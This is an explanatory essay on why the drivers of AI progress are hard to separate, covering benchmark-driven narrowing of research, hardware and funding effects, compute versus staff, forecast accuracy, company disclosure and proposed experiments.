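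For the next two decades, several families of methods were about equally accurate, and researchers also cared about other qualities. Many papers included a learning curve, a chart of accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose a new method gets 75 percent of answers right after 1,000 examples, compared with 60 percent for the established method, but after a million examples the established method leads by 90 percent to 85. The learning curve shows that the new method is better when data are scarce, while a table of final scores shows only that it is less accurate after a million examples.

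Koch and Peterson found that tables of final scores have largely replaced learning curves. In their data, the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on other methods stayed roughly level, so its share of the fast-growing field shrank. They attribute this partly to career incentives. If journals and conferences reward record scores, the safest plan for a researcher is to slightly improve the best current model. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are so hard to interpret that researchers struggle to judge them by anything except their scores, which makes benchmarks even more important.

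This narrowing is a loss only if some of the neglected methods would have produced useful results. Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarks with much of the field's speed, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking. The other methods may have declined because they were worse. Publication counts can't show whether this is true, because they would fall both for a bad method and for a good one whose strengths the benchmarks didn't reward.

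### Famous problems as benchmarks

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, made a similar complaint about AI companies. They wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

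A famous math problem makes an attractive benchmark because a proof is either correct or not, and a computer can often check it. Nobody has a scoring rule for a better definition, or for a proof that helps students see why a theorem is true. So a company that wants a clear, impressive result has a reason to prefer the famous problem, even if mathematicians would learn more from other work.

Harris (2026) warned in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, that industry publicity was giving a distorted picture of what mathematicians are trying to do. Harris also coauthored the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which, according to The Next Web, tells policymakers that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

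Secrecy makes the problem worse, because other researchers can't build on methods they haven't seen. Scientific American notes that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal.

The medalists' statement is an expert judgment and doesn't measure how many mathematicians have changed what they work on. Famous problems guided mathematics long before AI, and this often helped the field because failed attempts produced new theory. That benefit could shrink if AI systems find solutions without producing theory that people can use, but a proof that contains a new idea may help mathematicians whether a person or an AI found it.

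### Whether AI research has narrowed

The main attempt to measure narrowing comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They used a program that groups words into topics according to which papers they appear in, and kept 557 topics. They then calculated the diversity of AI research in several ways, one of which is the Rao-Stirling index:

D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

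Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on two different topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum covers every ordered pair. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper are far apart. If research is split evenly between two topics at a distance of 0.4, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If one topic grows to 90 percent, the index falls to 0.07. With an even split and a distance of 0.8, it would be 0.4.

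By this index, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and was roughly flat from 2017 until the data end in 2020, though some of the other calculations show a slight decline at the end. "Stopped broadening" therefore describes the result better than "narrowed". Koch and Peterson's finding can still be right, because different topics can share a method. Advertising, medical scans and self-driving cars count as separate topics even if researchers use the same kind of network for all three.

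Klinger and colleagues also found that company research was less diverse than other research in samples of equal size. The evidence was much weaker when they compared 188 individual organizations, adjusting for the year and the number of papers. The gap between companies and other organizations exceeded twice its standard error in only 5 of 18 regressions. The organizations with the narrowest research included leading universities, such as Stanford and MIT, as well as Google and Microsoft. These rankings are imprecise, but they suggest that competing at the frontier may narrow an organization's research whether or not it is a company.

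Later studies have tested parts of the claim. Zhao and colleagues found that academic and company papers on language were growing more alike, but that ideas flowed in both directions, so companies weren't simply setting the agenda. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared papers and the code released with them, and found that purely academic teams still worked quite differently from companies, while mixed teams chose questions closer to the companies' and had more success. A preprint by Beichen Lu and colleagues, with data up to 2025, suggests that breakthroughs can make ideas less diverse. All three studies use different measures from Klinger and colleagues, so it is hard to say whether the plateau turned into a decline after ChatGPT came out.

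### Steering research or backing winners

Company money may draw researchers to a topic, or companies may fund researchers who already work on it. Either would produce a correlation between funding and topics.

The timing of investments suggests that companies mostly followed researchers into deep learning at first, though they may have steered research later. Google started a deep learning team in 2011, but most of the large investments came after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Companies then paid for bigger clusters, free software and high salaries, which gave researchers more reason to choose deep learning.

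Data on chips are ambiguous in the same way. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analyzed 5,357 papers from language-processing conferences, 111 of which won awards. Papers with ten times as many GPUs had 1.7 times the odds of winning an award (95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.4). For an average paper, that is the difference between a chance of about 2.1 percent and one of about 3.5 percent. Newer chips made no clear difference. Award committees may prefer large experiments, or the best research groups may have more GPUs.

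One way to separate the explanations is to follow researchers before and after they receive company money. Suppose professors with company grants increase their share of papers on language models from 20 to 50 percent, while similar professors without grants go from 20 to 35. The estimated effect of the grants is

(50 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 15 percentage points

This is half the raw increase, because the topic was becoming more popular anyway. The estimate is too high if companies picked professors who were already about to switch.

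Comparing applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed it would largely solve that problem, since the two groups should be very similar. A lottery among good applicants would be even better. Companies would have to release their scores for rejected applicants. Even then, the comparison would miss professors who chose a company's favorite topic in order to apply.

Unexpected events can also help separate the effects of hardware and funding. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes the shift to deep learning as largely unanticipated by mainstream researchers, so few could have prepared for it. Departments that happened to own GPUs in 2012 could be compared with similar departments that didn't, but company money arrived so soon afterward that it would be hard to separate its effects from those of the GPUs. A sudden cut in a company's grants, made for financial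 reasons unrelated to the research, would better isolate the effect of funding. If researchers kept working on the same topics after the cut, the grants probably weren't what had kept them there.

To test for the hardware lottery, a team could tune two designs with equal care and run each on several kinds of chips. If one design needs fewer FLOP than the other but takes longer on GPUs, it may have been passed over because it suits GPUs poorly. Researchers could also check whether work on an operation grows after a new chip speeds it up, compared with work on similar operations that the chip doesn't help. But chipmakers usually choose to speed up operations that are already popular, so, as with the data on grants, the work might have grown anyway.

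Conferences could test the influence of benchmarks by hiding a paper's scores from half of its reviewers. If reviewers rated unusual methods higher without the scores, benchmarks are holding those methods back. To learn whether the methods deserve more support, someone would have to fund several years of work on one of them, including suitable chips and software, without promising scores to justify the expense.

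## Why the drivers are hard to tell apart, and what data would help

Compute, staff, data and spending have all grown quickly together, so researchers can give each a very different weight in explaining AI progress and still match the record. For example, a hypothetical company might quadruple its compute and double its research effort (here, just the work of its staff) every year. One economist thinks each doubling of compute adds 4 points to the capability of the company's models and each doubling of research effort adds 2. Another thinks compute adds 1 point per doubling and research effort adds 8. Both estimates predict a gain of 10 points a year.

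| Year | Compute | Research effort | Capability if compute matters most | Capability if research effort matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| 4, with no new chips | 64 | 16 | 32 | 38 |

Another ten years of the same growth would not show which economist is right. Their predictions differ only in year 4, when the company stops buying chips. Progress then falls from 10 points a year to 2 under one economist's formula and to 8 under the other's.

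Small departures from the trend are of limited help in telling the drivers apart. If compute grew eightfold in one year instead of fourfold, the economists would predict gains of 14 and 11 points. But if their figure for compute were wrong by a factor of two, the prediction of 14 would be off by 4 points, which is more than the 3-point difference between the predictions.

Real data have the same problem. Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 next to the time horizons of its models, and the two lines rise at almost the same rate. Any other input that grew exponentially would fit about as well. Whitfill and Wu fitted two equations to the same 27 observations and got opposite answers about whether staff can replace compute. The equations explained 86 and 98 percent of the variation, but the better fit comes mostly from having training compute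 on both sides of the equation.

### Secrecy, worn-out benchmarks and feedback

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its number of weights and the amount of text it was trained on, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that developers of several of the largest systems no longer publish the number of weights, the size of the dataset or the length of training. That blocks both methods, and as a result two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ 60-fold.

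*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the topics developers disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, but some developers also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

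Once models score near the maximum on a capability benchmark, doubling an input can hardly raise the score, so the input looks useless even if it still improves the models. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, has reached that point. The best score was 2 percent before OpenAI's o3 model and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts it at 94 percent by September 2026.

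Developers can also train models for a particular test. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Such overlap can make software progress look faster than it is. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the error is modest, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, but has no measurement of it.

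The drivers also cause one another. Suppose a new training method raises the score of a company's model by 10 points. The better model brings in more revenue, which pays for an extra doubling of compute, and that adds another 4 points. The method is worth 10 points if the chip budget is held fixed, or 14 if the gain from the extra compute is included. Both numbers are correct, but an analyst who adds the method's 14 points to the chips' 4 counts the gain from the chips twice.

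Causes can run in the other direction too. A company may buy chips because its researchers have found a promising way to use them, so an analysis can credit compute with gains that came from the researchers' idea. Whitfill criticizes efficiency estimates for a similar reason, which is that a developer's skill is linked to the size of its training runs. Historical data can't remove this link because they don't show what would have happened if, for example, GPT-4 had been trained again with ten times the compute and the methods of its day.

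### Forecasts that were too low

Researchers who understood the drivers well should be able to predict progress. In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting political events, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still forecast too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

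Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters expected models to reach a three-hour time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

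Forecasts for a single year have looked better. Epoch AI found that in its survey for 2025, the median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath was almost exactly right. The median was about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Although forecasters often misjudged how fast capability would grow, they were right, according to Todd, that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

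It also does not show that they gave the wrong weights to compute or research. A forecast can be too low because the forecaster underestimated how much the inputs would grow. If the two economists had expected the company's compute to double in a year instead of quadrupling, they would have predicted gains of 6 and 9 points. Both forecasts would have been too low, even though one of the formulas might be exactly right.

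In March 2025, Todd argued that pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra inference compute and software that lets models work as agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. So far they have. Todd's own errors came from not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and from often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Todd had also misread the scale, treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as similar to one from 10 to 12 percent. In log-odds, the rise from 2 to 4 percent is a gain of 0.71, which is closer to the gain from 10 to 20 percent (0.81) than to the gain from 10 to 12 percent (0.20).

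The misses are not independent evidence either, because the same new models raised the scores on most of the tests. Company leaders' better record could come from inside information or from habitual optimism, which makes forecasts more accurate when progress is fast. Conditional forecasts would be more useful. If forecasters had predicted how capable models would be with two and four times the compute, researchers could compare the result with the forecast for the amount actually used, and learn something about whether the forecasters were right about the effect of compute.

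### Data that companies could publish

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists measurements that AI companies could make and share. The most basic is the training compute of models released after 2024. Researchers usually calculate software progress as the part of capability growth that compute doesn't explain, much as economists calculate productivity growth. Any error in the compute figure therefore causes an equal error in the estimate of software progress.

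Frontier models have gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each 6.5-point gain requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e, so effective compute must have grown about 8.6-fold a year (e^(14/6.5)). If the training compute of the best models doubled each year, software must have improved 4.3-fold a year; if it grew fivefold, software improved only 1.7-fold. Published training compute figures would largely settle whether software improves twofold or tenfold a year, if they also covered post-training. But competitors could use the same calculation to work out how good a company's methods are, which gives the company a strong reason to keep its figures private.

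Data on how companies split their research budgets between staff and chips would help with a different dispute, over which of the two contributes more to research. If a company spends its money well, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by 1%. Suppose staff double in a year and compute quadruples. Effort then grows 3.2-fold if two thirds of the budget goes to chips, and 2.5-fold if two thirds goes to staff. If software improves threefold over the same year, the return to research is 0.95 in the first case and 1.19 in the second, so the budget shares determine whether it is above or below 1.

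Cunningham and colleagues would also like staff figures that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff. Competitors could use such figures to recruit, and budget shares would show them a company's priorities. Budget shares also reflect what managers believe is worth buying, so they would be misleading if managers were wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how companies divide their research budgets between running AI systems and other inputs. OpenAI said the share of research compute running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.3 to 30 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from older studies that one more point on the index is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. If running those workers takes 20 percent of the research budget, a one-point gain adds 3 to 6 percent to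 research effort. The share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach 15 percent, the paper's threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

Knowing this number would narrow the dispute over how much AI is speeding up its own development, although the estimate behind the 15 to 30 percent combines studies of different tasks and models. A company might refuse to publish it because a high share would show competitors that automated research is worthwhile and might worry governments. Some companies may not know the number, since the same chips can run a coding assistant for both a researcher and a product team.

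Measuring AI's contribution directly would avoid some of these assumptions. Researchers could measure the share of technical advances that AI produced, or run a trial in which randomly chosen teams get a new model while others keep the old one for a few weeks. Current estimates rely heavily on people's own impressions, which range from a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers to about 4 times in Anthropic's staff survey. A trial could show which estimate is closer to the truth, but it would deprive some teams of a better tool, and the result could disappoint investors if the gain is small or bring regulation if it is large.

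Companies could answer some of these questions without revealing their budgets. The return to research depends on growth rates and shares, which a company could publish without any dollar amounts. It could also let an outside group check its records and publish a summary, as METR has done at Anthropic. Listing on a stock market has also forced MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic to disclose some information. IBM scored 95 in Wan and colleagues' index, so extensive disclosure is possible, but IBM probably has fewer secrets that frontier competitors want.

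### Proposed experiments

Tests that change one component of a model at a time can separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute, and Epoch AI has called for larger tests of this kind. The main worry is that results from small models don't carry over to large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that an innovation can also fail at small scale but work at large scale. For example, reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

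Training runs of 10²² FLOP would be a useful step. Each would be at least 10,000 times larger than any run in Gundlach and colleagues' study and about 50,000 times smaller than Grok 4's. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed would need roughly 6,900 hours per run, which costs $10,000 to $21,000 at recent rental prices. Testing ten components at five learning rates each would take 50 runs and cost about $0.5 million to $1 million. A frontier company could easily afford this, but it would be a large expense for a university group. A full test would cost more because it would also vary the training data and include post-training.

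To learn how far staff and chips can replace each other, a company could randomly assign teams to work as usual or to get twice the staff, twice the chips, or twice as much of both. If doubling either one alone raised output by about 40 percent, extra staff could make up for a shortage of chips to a useful extent. If neither helped much alone but doubling both doubled output, extra staff would be nearly useless without more chips.

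Such a trial would be expensive and noisy. One team might find the best idea of the year by luck, and teams talk to one another, so one team's discovery would soon help the rest. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of extra people, which would be cheaper. But METR's agent on the NanoGPT task ran out of improvements much sooner than people did, so the results might not apply to human researchers. One reader of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* doubted that its proposals were feasible, and would rather study the obstacles, such as AI's need for many examples, that prevent it from doing particular research tasks.

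The cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers could detect a strict need for researchers and compute in fixed proportions, but little else. Doubling the researchers raises output by similar amounts whether the two inputs are moderate substitutes or moderate complements, so few managers could tell those cases apart. Asking about ten times the researchers with the same compute would separate them better. If the inputs were equally important, output would be 4.3 times as high with an elasticity of substitution of 2, and 1.8 times as high with an elasticity of 0.5. However, no manager has experience with such a large increase.

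### A slowdown in compute as a test

The drivers would be easier to tell apart if one of them slowed while the others kept growing. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues worked out what a slowdown in compute would do if compute were the only input to AI research. Their model has two steps:

growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

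If s is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, r is the return to research, and both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, g, then the time horizon grows at s × (1 + r) × g. Halving g therefore halves the time horizon's growth rate. For example, if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, a time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double every 14.

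When they added staff to the model and let staff keep growing, halving compute growth cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent, giving a doubling time of nearly 13 months. The calculation seems to apply to staff the exponent of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute. Putting the exponents the right way round barely changes the result. If OpenAI's compute grows 3.7-fold a year, the cut is 47 percent when staff grow 1.6-fold a year and 44 percent when they grow 2.3-fold.

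The evidence for the model is thin. The model requires s to stay constant, so Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in 30 data points, or 95 percent after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. But the gains seemed to level off among the largest models, and other theories would also predict a constant slope. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

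Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. An AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years. If the returns to compute diminish, even a system that completes one-week tasks half the time would be delayed by seven years instead of two. Time horizons have grown faster since, so the dates are out of date, but the proportional relationship is still worth testing.

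Growth in final training runs paused after 2023, but this was not a fair test because companies' total compute kept growing quickly. A slowdown in total compute would be informative if its cause had nothing to do with the quality of the models. If investors stopped paying because new models had disappointed them, slow progress would be both a cause and a result of the slowdown. Companies would probably stop hiring too, so compute and staff would again move together.

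Local opposition to data centers comes closer to what researchers need. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Researchers could compare companies that lost a site with similar companies that didn't, and see whose models improved faster over the next year or two. But a company that loses a site can rent chips elsewhere, so researchers would also need to know how much compute each company used.
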